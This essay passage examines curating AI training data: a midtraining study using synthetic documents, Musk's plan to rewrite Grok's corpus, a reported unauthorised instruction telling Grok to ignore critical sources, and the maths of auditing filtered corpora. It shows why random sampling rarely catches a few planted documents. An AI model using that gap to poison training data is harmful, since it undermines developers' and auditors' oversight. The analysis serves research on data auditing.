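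Someone who controls a training run can do much more, at least at first. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant on about 2,500 synthetic documents that associated helpful AI assistants with compassion for animals. They trained another copy on a similar number of conversations in which an assistant gave compassionate answers. Both copies then received ordinary fine-tuning unrelated to animals. The scores are from a test of moral reasoning about animals.

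| Ordinary fine-tuning examples | Trained on documents | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' large advantage had disappeared after 5,000 examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would use. The comparison was also unfair, because the model trained on documents received about 27 times as many tokens. But in a separate comparison with documents about urban density, the animal documents made a model more compassionate towards people, and this difference remained after ordinary fine-tuning.

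The effects of Geodesic's documents about well-behaved AIs lasted much better through post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain this, since they added their documents to a finished assistant, while Geodesic added its documents to a base model. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's scores also call for some caution because the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the documents and graded the answers. Scores were about nine points lower with documents written by two other models, which could mean that Gemini wrote better documents or preferred answers in its own style.

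### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

Elon Musk has proposed a far more ambitious change to the training data of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. According to *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (Ngo, 2025), Musk announced on 20 June 2025 that the next version would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors. xAI would then retrain the model on the result. He argued that there is "far too much garbage" in any model trained on uncorrected data.

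This argument has some merit, since the web is full of errors and Maini and colleagues made a model safer by having another model rewrite risky pages. But their rewrites added context about harm, whereas Musk wanted Grok to decide what is true. BitDegree's *Grok 3.5* reports that Musk also asked users for "divisive facts" that were "politically incorrect but true", and that critics feared the plan would rewrite history to fit personal views.

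xAI's record gave some reason to worry. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge* reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change but said it was unauthorised. Users could notice such an instruction, and the company could reverse it in minutes. If the same preference had guided the rewriting of a corpus, xAI would have had to retrain the model to remove it.

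It is unclear whether xAI ever retrained Grok on a rewritten corpus. The most visible related project is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) describes it as a copy of Wikipedia to which Grok added details and more articles. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the text. PCWPlus' *Elon Musk AI-Wikipediája hónapok óta halott* reports on an analysis of 225,496 suggestions, which found that the system had accepted or rejected none of them after 24 April 2026.

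Reviews of Grokipedia have been mixed to poor. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) also credits the project with showing that AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet, which is useful for filling gaps in a corpus. The stalled corrections matter more for the plan to retrain Grok, because a model trained on the encyclopedia would learn its mistakes, and people who spotted them would have no way to get them fixed.

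### Can people inspect a curated corpus?

A defender of curation can reply that every corpus reflects somebody's choices, and that a curated one at least lets people check them. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* develops this argument. It proposes training a model, using it to remove documents that violate a written constitution, training a new model on the rest, and repeating. People can then read a sample of the final corpus, which is easier than reading a network's parameters.

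If each round removes a fraction $p$ of the remaining harmful documents, a fraction $(1-p)^n$ of the original number is left after $n$ rounds. With $p$ at 80%, two rounds leave 4%. The process must eventually stop because it only removes documents. It ends with a corpus from which the model trained on it would remove nothing more. This doesn't guarantee that the corpus is good, because the model may share its faults, and even an empty corpus would meet this condition.

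The formula also assumes that each new model catches some of what the previous ones missed. If every model misses the same 10% of harmful documents, more rounds of filtering will not remove them. Later models might even become worse filters. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained with the strictest toxicity filter were the worst at recognising abuse. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* acknowledges this risk, but suggests that harmful text would stand out as unusual to a model trained only on clean text. The proposal includes no experiments, so this suggestion is untested.

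It also describes a gentler version that reweights documents instead of removing them. A model compares pairs of documents, and the method multiplies each document's weight by the share of comparisons it wins. But the effect compounds over repeated rounds. If one document wins 60% of its comparisons and another 40%, and those rates stay the same, the second has only 13% of the first one's weight after five rounds and under 2% after ten. The effect of a slight political leaning in the comparing model would compound in the same way.

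Reading a random sample is a good way to find common problems. If a fraction $f$ of documents is objectionable, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of $n$ is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

Reviewers who read a random sample of 3,000 documents have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of something that makes up 0.1% of the corpus. At the rate that Waight and colleagues measured in CulturaX, the sample would contain about 49 documents with state-coordinated text, though reviewers would still have to recognise it. Sampling is impractical for finding a few planted documents. Olmo 3's developers had 9.7 billion web documents after deduplication, and if 250 of them were planted, reviewers would need to read about 116 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Automated searches could cover the whole corpus, but reviewers would then have to trust another model or set of rules.

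Inspection also requires access. Outsiders could audit C4, CulturaX and FineWeb because anyone can download them, even though their developers filtered them only lightly by this proposal's standards. Few large developers publish their training data, so curation usually makes inspection easier only for the company that made the corpus. A company unwilling to publish could still let independent auditors draw their own samples. Those samples should include the removed documents because, as *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* points out, they show what the model classifies as harmful.
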